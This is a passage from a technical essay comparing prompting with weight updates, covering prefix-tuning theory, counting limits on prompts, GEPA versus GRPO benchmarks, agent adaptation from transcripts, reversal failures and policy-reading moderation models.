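This suggests that prompts are better at selecting skills than at teaching them. The clearest experiments are in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023), which used prefix-tuning, a method that puts learned vectors in front of the input at every layer of the model. A prefix can do everything a soft prompt can, and a soft prompt can do everything a text prompt can, so a task that no prefix can make the model do is also beyond any text prompt.

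| What the small transformer had learned | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks at random: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90 to 98% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each number by how often it occurs | 1% |

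The first model could sort only in ascending order. Full retraining taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but it completely lost the ability to sort in ascending order, an example of catastrophic forgetting. The prefix worked when the model had already learned the task but had no indication of which task to do, and it also worked for a new task that combined two old ones. It failed at counting repeats, although that task is simple enough for a transformer with two layers and two heads to solve exactly.

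Most of the shop's updates are selection in this sense. The assistant can already compare an amount with a limit, so the prompt only has to supply the limit. A fact missing from the weights differs from a missing skill, because attention can copy a fact from the prompt.

These were tiny models that answered without intermediate steps. The boundary is less sharp for a large model that can write out its reasoning. If it can follow instructions one at a time, a written procedure can let it complete a task it has never done.

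### How many answers can 100 tokens determine?

One limit on prompting is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Now take n yes/no questions and put each of them to the model separately, always after the same prompt. If the model is deterministic, each prompt produces exactly one answer key, which is a list of n yeses and noes. There are 2ⁿ possible keys. Once 2ⁿ exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰, there are more keys than prompts, and some keys have no prompt that produces them. This happens when

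n > 500 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1,660.96

which means from 1,661 questions onwards. At 1,671 questions, fewer than one key in a thousand is reachable. The argument makes no assumptions about the model's size, design or training.

A token from this vocabulary carries at most 16.6 bits, enough to settle 16.6 yes/no questions, so a full window of one million tokens can settle at most 16.6 million. The same limit applies to weights, but they hold more. The rank-16 adapter described earlier has 131,072 entries for a single matrix. At 16 bits each, those entries hold as much information as about 126,000 tokens could carry.

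The limit matters only when the answers follow no pattern. "Approve refunds up to $120" takes a handful of tokens and determines the answer for every amount. But no 100-token prompt can specify which of 5,000 customers have paid a deposit, unless the payments follow a rule. Such a list is better stored in a database than in the prompt or the weights.

Petrov and colleagues give a more extreme version with a one-token prompt, a one-token question and a one-token answer. With V tokens in the vocabulary, there are V^V ways to assign an answer to every question but only V prompts. For V = 100,000, these are 10^500,000 assignments and 10^5 prompts. Soft prompts are not limited in this way, because a vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one such vector encodes the whole table of answers, and the model looks up the right entry.

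### Transformers built for prompting

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that for any desired precision there is a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate every Lipschitz function. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This transformer is one of several whose designers chose the weights to make prompts powerful.

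The proof divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, so that there are finitely many possible functions, and numbers them. With ten input values and ten output values, for example, there are 10¹⁰ functions. The proof constructs a transformer whose weights contain all of them, so here too the prompt selects a function, by giving its number.

Other constructions need fewer attention heads or layers. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports one that needs only a single attention head, with a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the input. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses eight layers but replaces a component of the first layer.

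Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function, given the right text prompt. The prompt is a program in a small machine language, with instructions such as "write 0 on tape A" or "if the cell contains 1, go to line 12". The transformer runs the program by writing down each step. It needs these steps because a transformer that answers at once can't tell whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring position.

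We can infer little from these constructions about a model like Claude or Llama, whose weights come from training on text, because nobody has shown that training leads to weights like these. The constructions can also require impractically long prompts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one of them would need a prompt of length more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two question–answer pairs, each two tokens long, whereas the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

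Two results from 2026 do without special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, took a transformer with one attention layer and completely random weights, and proved that soft prompts can still make it approximate any function in a broad class. Each of the n prompt vectors stands for a point xᵢ where the value yᵢ of the function is known, possibly with some noise. Attention then computes

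f(x) ≈ Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is large when x is close to xᵢ. This is a weighted average of the known values in which near points count most. The catch is the number of points. By their formula, for a fairly smooth function of one variable, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many prompt vectors. With ten variables it takes about a million times as many. The prompt has to contain a dense sample of the function, and the model only fills in the gaps.

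Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, found a system prompt that makes an instruction-tuned version of Llama 4 carry out all 1,857 rules of a Lag system, a simple computer that reads two symbols from the front of a string and writes one or two at the end. This Lag system can run any program, so the model can too, provided that something outside it stores the string and feeds it in piece by piece. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) had already shown the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules. The 2026 study also found that even untrained models can run any program once a separate network has learned to translate the symbols for them.

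Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds "programmability", making a suitable prompt easier to find, and that when a model fails at a simple task, the prompt is at fault. This is true in the sense that some input would have worked, but that input might be a long program in the code of a primitive machine, and running it would take one call to the model per rule. The result doesn't conflict with the counting example, because it sets no limit on the length of the input.

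### What a prefix does to attention

For a model whose weights are simply given, the outlook is worse. Petrov and colleagues explain why the prefix couldn't teach a model to sort in the other direction. Suppose that a prefix of one vector takes a share a of the attention at position i. The remaining tokens then get

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) · Aᵢⱼ

and the output of the attention step changes from tᵢ to

t′ᵢ = a · v + (1 − a) · tᵢ

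where v is the value vector of the prefix. If three tokens had 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the attention and the prefix takes half, they are left with 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The first token still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix can draw attention away from the input and push the output in the fixed direction v, but it can't make the model look at the largest number first when its weights look for the smallest. Full retraining changes the weights that produce the queries and keys, and so can reverse the order.

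This push is still useful. A model that has learned several tasks may work on all of them in parallel and choose one later, in which case a constant push is enough to change which one it chooses. That would explain the high scores in the second row of the table. A longer prefix can push in more directions, but in the models that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention over the prefix hardly varied with the input, so most of the extra capacity went unused. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) had reported a similar pattern in practice, with scores improving up to 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text, then falling slightly.

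The formula is exact for a single attention layer of any transformer. It applies less directly to a stack of layers, because the prompt's effect on one layer changes the vectors that the next layer uses to compute its queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues show that the next layer's attention does change, though in a more restricted way than retraining allows. For deep models, they rely on a structural argument and experiments with small networks. Nobody has proved that a prompt can't redirect attention in a deep layer of a large language model.

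Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved, also for one layer, that when two inputs end in the same token but differ elsewhere, there are pairs of target outputs that no soft prompt of any length can produce. The prompt's contribution to the final position depends only on the prompt and that last token, so it is the same for both inputs, apart from its strength. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank, which is rarely true in practice, and that the small network after the attention step doesn't amplify its input too much. Meyer and colleagues dropped most of these conditions and extended the result to several heads, but still only for one layer.

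The 2023 paper also gives conditions under which a model with many layers can't learn from a prompt to return the same output for different inputs. Real models do this whenever they label thousands of different reviews "positive". Either they don't meet the conditions, or the difference is that the theorem concerns exact output vectors, while a user needs only the right word. The paper also has a more modest result comparing soft prompts with adapters in a single layer. A soft prompt needs a number of trainable values at least proportional to the number of examples it must memorise, while a proportional number is enough for a LoRA adapter.

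### A ceiling that longer prompts don't lift

Meyer and colleagues proved two limits for transformers with any fixed weights and any number of layers, using counting arguments adapted to soft prompts. There are infinitely many soft prompts, but if a model is Lipschitz, nearly identical prompts give nearly identical outputs, and only finitely many prompts produce noticeably different outputs. The count depends on the largest permitted size r of a prompt vector, the tolerated error ε, and L, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a small change in its input.

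According to one theorem, the number of arbitrary question–answer pairs that a prompt can fix grows at most in proportion to its length. If answers are one token long, r is 100 times ε and L is 10, the limit is about 2.3 pairs per prompt vector. Deep networks can have a much larger L, but even L = 10²⁰ raises the limit only to about 15, because the limit depends on the logarithm of L. The theorem is therefore informative for real models, at least for lists of unrelated facts.

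The other theorem sets a limit that holds for prompts of any length. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportions of the different vectors in it, and only a limited number of mixtures can be told apart at a given precision. Beyond a certain number of pairs, a prompt can produce hardly any of the possible sets of answers. But that number is enormous. Ignoring a constant that the proof doesn't specify, it grows roughly like (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of entries in a vector. For BERT-base, a small older language model, d is 768 and r is about 30, so even with L = 1 the limit is more than 10¹³⁰⁰ pairs.

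The true ceiling may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show where it is. Meyer and colleagues present the theorem as a formal justification for the observed decline in performance with long contexts. That seems too strong, since models start to make mistakes with prompts of ordinary length, where the theorem implies nothing about performance.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

Most prompts are plain text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such prompts affect a model as its answers get longer. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, the prompt's benefit per token of the answer shrinks towards zero, although it may still shape the opening. If the prompt grows much faster than the answer, the model gives the same answer to every question that has the same length and the same last token. A prompt whose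 length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only some transformers.

Both effects come from dilution. If all attention scores lie between −B and B, then in a text of n tokens no single token can get a larger share of attention than

e²ᴮ / n

As n grows, each token's influence has to fall, but how soon depends on B. The bound has no effect until n reaches about 22,000 tokens for B = 5, or about 485 million for B = 10. The theorems hold for any fixed transformer but do not specify its thresholds, and a model with sharply focused attention may never reach them in use. Yu and colleagues' advice to keep prompts in proportion to answers is therefore hard to apply. Many assistants write replies of a few sentences from instructions thousands of tokens long.

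Short prompts have a firmer limit because there are fewer of them than there are long outputs. To make a model output any string of 1,000 arbitrary tokens, the prompt needs about 1,000 tokens, and the user could write out the answer in the same number.

### Finding the best prompt, and trusting it

Even when a good prompt exists, finding it can be infeasible. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length achieves a given score on a task is NP-complete, even if the task has only one question. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer that has a successful prompt exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding the best prompt is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

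This is a worst-case statement, so good prompts may still be easy to find for a trained model, which responds sensibly to plain instructions. But it does mean that an optimiser such as GEPA can't guarantee that it has found the best of the 10⁵⁰⁰ candidate prompts.

The last of their results concerns whether a prompt that does well on a set of examples will do well on new cases. Let ℓ be the length of the prompt, T the size of the vocabulary and δ the acceptable risk of being wrong. The success rate on the examples is within ε of the true rate if the number of examples N is at least

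N ≥ (√(8ℓ ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

For a 10-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 100,000 examples. For a 100-token prompt it gives about 945,000. In practice, people test prompts on far fewer. But Yu and colleagues use another constructed transformer to show that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, with 100 examples, there can be a 38-token prompt that leads the model to get all the examples right and nearly everything else wrong.

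The requirement is so strict because the guarantee has to cover every possible string of tokens, including gibberish that happens to fit the examples. A developer who writes 1,000 candidate prompts in advance and scores each on 500 examples faces a much weaker requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,000 measured success rates are then within about 10 points of the true ones, with 95 per cent confidence, however long the prompts are. But optimisers such as GEPA write new prompts after seeing how earlier ones did on the examples, so the candidates depend on those examples and the real error can be larger.

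## Do good prompts match weight updates on the same task?

Several groups have compared prompts and weight updates on the same model and task, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a task needs a new skill or only one the model already has. Since 2025, prompts have scored higher surprisingly often. But nearly all the models were small, and in one of the main comparisons the prompts were also tuned with richer information than the weights were.

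### Rewriting a prompt from its failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the prompt optimiser of that name and compared it with GRPO on six tasks. GEPA learns from one set of example tasks, the training set, and scores its prompts on another, the validation set. It starts with a single plain prompt in a pool and repeats these steps until it has used up a fixed number of attempts:

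1. It picks a prompt from the pool.
2. It runs the model with that prompt on three training tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls and the results.
3. A scoring program returns a number for each task and a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the explanations, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
5. The new prompt runs on the same three tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

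At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

For step 1, GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, because a search that always improves the best prompt so far tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt B solves only task 3. A has the better average, but GEPA keeps B because it solves a task that A doesn't, and it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. On four of the tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 for always choosing the best prompt.

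The prompts GEPA produces are long and specific. One of the tasks, HotpotQA, has questions that require information from several documents. GEPA began with a one-line instruction to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first document. Its final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini tells the model to search for what is still missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should look up the region.

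### Six tasks and 24,000 attempts

The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task, and GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051. Scores are percentages on test questions that neither method had used.

| Task | What the model has to do | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
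| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

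Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points. HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than 90 per cent of that advantage, and GEPA's average lead on the other four tasks is only about 0.7 points. With at most 300 test questions per task, chance alone could produce gaps of two or three points. GRPO's win on AIME is also uncertain, because it amounts to 9 more correct answers in 150 attempts at 30 problems.

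The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. The full search on that task took 3,593 attempts, and the average across all six tasks was 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's budget. GEPA used most of these attempts to score candidate prompts. The counts exclude calls to the model that writes new prompts.

In these runs, GRPO trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter rather than all the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues tried several training settings by hand, but the training was still light. They accumulated gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, over 20 steps before every update. If that description is literal, a 500-step run updated the adapter only about 25 times, which would help explain why 24,000 attempts improved the HotpotQA score by one point. The restriction to an adapter doesn't seem to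 explain GEPA's lead, though. The lead was about the same on a shorter version of HoVer, where they let GRPO change every parameter.

GEPA also works on models whose weights are not public. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent, for a total of $86.

### Feedback in words and feedback as a number

HotpotQA and HoVer are both search tasks, and in both the written feedback lists the documents the model failed to find. Each failed attempt therefore gives GEPA a precise correction, while GRPO gets only a low score and has to compare many attempts to identify what the good ones had in common. So the comparison partly measures the value of written feedback. A company that can explain each failure in a sentence should probably try GEPA first, because GEPA can use that sentence directly when it rewrites the prompt.

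Weight training can also use written feedback. In SDPO, the model answers normally, then rereads its answer with a hint, such as the grader's comments or a successful attempt. Training moves the model's normal predictions towards the ones it made with the hint. In the agent experiments described below, SDPO alone lowered the success rate from 28.8 to 27.1 per cent, so richer feedback doesn't guarantee a gain.

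When feedback is mostly noise, both prompt optimization and weight updates can make a model's predictions worse. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model adapted to filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. GEPA filled the prompt with general advice on financial analysis, and the model got worse at predicting later years. GRPO, which here could change every parameter, also made it worse, because the labels were so noisy that it often rewarded the wrong answer. The most successful method, a form of supervised fine-tuning that also kept the model close to its previous version, raised accuracy on later years from roughly 50 per cent before training to about 62 per cent.

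### Replaying past attempts

GEPA uses thousands of attempts to find a good instruction. An agent can also simply keep transcripts of its earlier work in the prompt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, compared this with weight updates.

The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and worked through 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bug reports for the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in a simulated set of apps, 22 measuring tasks in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database. The tasks arrived one at a time in five random orders. An agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made further attempts at the same task, and learned from those too. A good score therefore meant that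 lessons from earlier tasks had carried over.

The in-context agents kept whole transcripts, including tool output and the final verdict, in up to 75,776 tokens of prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four rules for choosing transcripts. The best rule added one successful attempt per task until the space ran out, then stopped. For the GRPO agents, they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter after each round of attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best rule in the last two columns.

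| Environment | No adaptation | GRPO alone | Transcripts alone | Transcripts and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bug reports | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File management | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Transcripts gave more than twice the gain of GRPO. Even the worst of the four rules reached 43.5 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one afterwards. But a transcript can help on the very next task, while GRPO had few attempts to learn from. It got 32 per task, or about 700 in each of the three smaller environments, compared with 24,000 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment.

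But a full allowance of transcripts would cost 3.8 cents per call at the cached flagship price, and an agent in this study could make up to 40 calls in one attempt.

Adding GRPO to the best rule gained 2.2 points, which isn't much when the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO helped more under a rule that also kept transcripts of failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and improving the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. It also added 6.4 points on bug reports for scikit-learn and 4.3 on a toxicology database, two larger environments that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried with a single task order. SDPO was less reliable, raising the average under two of the four rules and lowering it under the other two.

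The researchers took finished agents that had learned in both ways and removed either the adapter or the transcripts to see what each contributed. The complete agent did best in all eight comparisons. On the xarray tasks, one agent solved 43.8 per cent with both, 32.1 per cent with only the adapter and 23.6 per cent with only the transcripts. It had already seen these tasks, so the figures may partly reflect memorised solutions. Tiwari and colleagues built a method, Fast-Slow Training, on the same combination, and another method, WHALE, alternates between improving the harness and fine-tuning the model.

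### Why experienced agents skipped their checks

In the database environment, GRPO alone did about as well as the best set of transcripts, leading by only 0.4 points. In the other environments it trailed by 11 to 21 points. One likely reason is that the database environment had about twice as many tasks as the others, so the adapter got twice as much training while the space for transcripts stayed the same. Under the rules that kept both failed and successful attempts, the prompt had room for only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end.

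The transcripts also changed how the agents worked. In the file-management environment, agents normally look up how to call each app. With transcripts, they almost never did this, because the prompt already contained a working call, and success rose. In the database environment, agents increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any query to inspect the data or test the answer, a step they still needed. On the final task in one of the orders, all 16 attempts skipped this step.

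An agent can safely reuse what it knows about a database's layout, because the layout stays the same from task to task. But it has to judge whether each new query is correct. A transcript that goes straight from a familiar problem to a successful answer may encourage the agent to go straight to an answer on an unfamiliar problem too.

GRPO seems to correct this, because it rewards an attempt only for how well it does on the current task. Agents with both transcripts and GRPO also began to drop the exploratory queries, but later resumed them. In the other environments they still skipped the unnecessary lookups and checked their work more often. One file-management task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, one of whom had already paid it. In one attempt, an agent with transcripts alone requested $31.25 from each of the three roommates and submitted. An agent with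 both methods divided 119 by 4, requested $29.75 from each, and read the requests back before submitting. All 16 attempts with both methods passed, against 10 of 16 with transcripts alone.

Mirtaheri and colleagues avoid claiming that the extra checks caused the extra successes, and in some of their examples more checking went with fewer successes. In a task about counting orders, agents with transcripts and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed twice, while agents with transcripts and SDPO ran no queries and passed six times. In one of the failed attempts, the agent overlooked that two records could have the same timestamp, and the query returned a plausible total that didn't reveal the mistake.

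### A fact learned in one direction

A model trained on a fact can also fail to use it when a question reverses the fact. Suppose the kitchen shop trains an adapter on the sentence "The cordless kettle contains a lithium battery", and a customer asks which products contain lithium batteries. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reversal with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

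The researchers used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always gave the name before the description for one group of celebrities, and used both orders for another. The test gave a description from the first group and four names to choose from. A model that had never seen the data did about as well as guessing, which would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it chose names that had come after a description in training, and none of the correct names had. When the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model got nearly everything right.

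This is consistent with how attention works. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can start from either the name or the description and find the other. Training on the sentence only rewards the model for predicting later words from earlier ones.

As a fairly simple remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had the model read the training data and write out what followed from it. For example, it would write "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". After fine-tuning on the enlarged data set, the model did about as well on the celebrities as it had with everything in the prompt. On a larger set of invented facts about categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning on the enlarged data often worked better than prompting. This method takes more computing before deployment, but afterwards the facts no longer take up space in the prompt. The shop could do the same by adding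 questions and answers that start from the battery as well as from the kettle.

Prompting also had weaknesses. The researchers gave the model only an eighth of the largest data sets, because its answers got worse as the context grew. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also reduced its accuracy considerably. When the data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, neither method reliably drew the further conclusions.

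### How many examples there are

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses invented languages to compare the two methods with equal amounts of data. The "sentences" are strings of symbols that follow a grammar. In one language, a certain part of the string must be either 3 1 or 1 2 3. The researchers took 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and either put between 1 and 1,024 correct strings in the prompt or trained all of the model's weights on them.

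Each model was scored on how often it gave a randomly chosen new correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen string with one error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Some models' context windows were too short to fit that many examples in a prompt. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When the test strings came from the same language as the examples, fine-tuning outscored prompting for most models, and its lead grew with more data.

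Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. This time the two methods performed equally, and both coped only with the language that differed by a single rule.

This seems to contradict Lampinen and colleagues, who found that learning from the prompt generalised further. The results probably differ because the new cases required different things. A model that understands English can work out the reverse of a sentence about a celebrity. But it can't infer from the original strings which grammar rules the researchers will change next, so no way of learning from those strings could help much. The models also differed, since Ghosh and colleagues used versions without instruction training.

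Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caught up with prompting as the number of examples grew. They invented a mathematical procedure that adds a term's exponent to its coefficient and adds 2 to the exponent, so that 3x² becomes 5x⁴, and combined it with similar rules for other functions. Prompting generally did better with only a few examples. More examples made little difference to the prompted model but steadily improved the fine-tuned one.

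For the shop, this suggests putting the first handful of conversations under a new policy into the prompt. An adapter becomes more attractive once there are several hundred conversations, especially if future ones will be similar.

### Models that read prompts badly

Prompting does little for a model that doesn't use the prompt. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared prompting with fine-tuning on three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and each method received five labelled reviews. Prompting got 48.5, 49.5 and 53.5 per cent right, which is about chance, while fine-tuning got 82, 85.5 and 87 per cent.

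Those last figures are remarkably high for five reviews, and Raja and Vats don't report how much the figures vary with the choice of reviews. The difference of more than 30 points shows how badly a prompt can do when the base model is weak, but it reveals little about current models, which can label a film review without any examples. Changing the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" sharply reduced the accuracy of prompting but had little effect on the fine-tuned models.

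Larger or newer models do not always learn better from their prompts. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral did better in context than the 12-billion one, and Llama-2-7B did better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. These differences mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. In-context results also got much worse when the invented language used tokens that the models had hardly seen in pre-training. On some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests of logical deduction, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash also lost the in-context advantage.

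A company that moves to a smaller model to save money may find that its prompt works less well and that it needs an adapter to recover the earlier performance. This applies most to unusual material such as product codes and internal jargon.

### Missing skills and larger models

Weight updates have the clearest advantage when the model lacks a skill. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a test of chained actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to a particular email. Without training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed no chains longer than one step. After supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger agent, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 20 per cent of five-step chains.

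On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers instead used a playbook, a file of advice that the agent builds up from its own attempts and reads in its prompt. This raised success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. They didn't give the playbook to the smaller model, so the comparison isn't direct. But the larger model could already complete about a third of the chains, while the smaller one had almost no successes to learn from and needed examples from a better agent.

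GRPO's higher score on AIME may be another example, since hard mathematics takes skill that a paragraph of instructions can't easily supply. But GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the same problems from 49.3 to 59.3 per cent, so a stronger model may have more skill for a prompt to bring out.

All of this evidence comes from models far below the current frontier. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B. In most of the GRPO experiments, training changed only an adapter, and the researchers who changed every parameter used models of 13 billion parameters at most. So none of these comparisons tests full retraining of a frontier model. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to learn better from both prompts and fine-tuning. Training budgets may matter as much as size, and updating a rank-32 adapter on 700 attempts is a much smaller effort than Cursor's further training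 of Composer 1.5.

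## When do a few tailored prompts suffice?

The comparisons above mostly test one prompt against one weight update on a fixed task. A deployer whose environment keeps changing usually plans instead to keep one frozen model and a small set of prompts, one for each environment. When a rule changes, someone edits only the prompt for that environment.

For this to work, the system has to choose the right prompt for each query, and the model has to do the job once it has that prompt. If the system chooses correctly with probability c, and the model succeeds with probability a on the right prompt and b on a wrong one, the overall success rate is

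c · a + (1 − c) · b

With c = 0.95, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, this comes to 87.5 per cent.

### Laws stored outside the model

Rules suit this plan because people already write them down. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes an early test with GPT-4 and 14 other models. The researchers collected 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws and regulations. The rest came from school textbooks on morality, professional codes of conduct and a collection of social norms.

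The rules stayed in a database. For each question, the system computed an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and looked up the rules with the nearest embeddings. It then put those rules into the prompt along with the question. If the question mentioned a province, the system searched only national laws and that province's laws. When a legislature amends a law, an editor replaces one entry in the database, and the system uses the new version from the next question on.

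One test used 411 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote from randomly chosen laws and human reviewers checked. Retrieved rules raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.43 to 94.65 per cent, and all the other models improved. When the researchers supplied the exact rule behind each question, GPT-4 reached 97.81 per cent, so imperfect retrieval lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points. On questions from China's national law examination, which probably need more reasoning, retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 57.21 to 62.25 per cent and made two small models, ChatGLM2-6B and Llama2-Chat-7B, less accurate.

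More retrieved text helped only up to a point. Another small model, ChatGLM3-6B, scored 79.32 per cent on the generated questions without rules and 84.18 per cent at its best, but fell to 82.48 per cent when the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text by 50 per cent.

None of the laws changed during the experiment. The results show that models can apply a rule they may never have learned, which is easier than replacing an old rule with a new one.

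### A classifier that reads its policy

Online platforms have to decide which posts to remove under rules that change every week. The traditional tool is a classifier trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It learns the policy from these labels rather than from the written text. If the policy changes, some labels become wrong, and someone has to correct them and retrain the classifier.

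OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that work differently. They read the policy and the post together at the time of use, reason about both, and return a verdict with an explanation. OpenAI recommends them in four situations:

- The harm is new or still changing, so the policy has to adapt quickly.
- The subject is too nuanced for a small classifier.
- The developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.
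- Accurate, explainable labels matter more than speed.

The scores come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Two of the tests use the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged posts that break the policy and R is the share of violations the model catches. The third test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets all of them right.

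| Model | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Several policies at once, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |

The safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models. OpenAI based them on an internal tool, which it trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. Fine-tuning added 2.5 to 4.2 points on the first two tests and 11.5 to 13.8 on the third, so it helped most when the model had several policies to follow. Both F1 tests used OpenAI's own policies or prompts adapted from them, so they may overstate how well the models would follow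 another company's policy.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that this reasoning takes too much time and compute to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out the content worth examining, but safety reasoning still took as much as 16 per cent of all compute in some recent launches.

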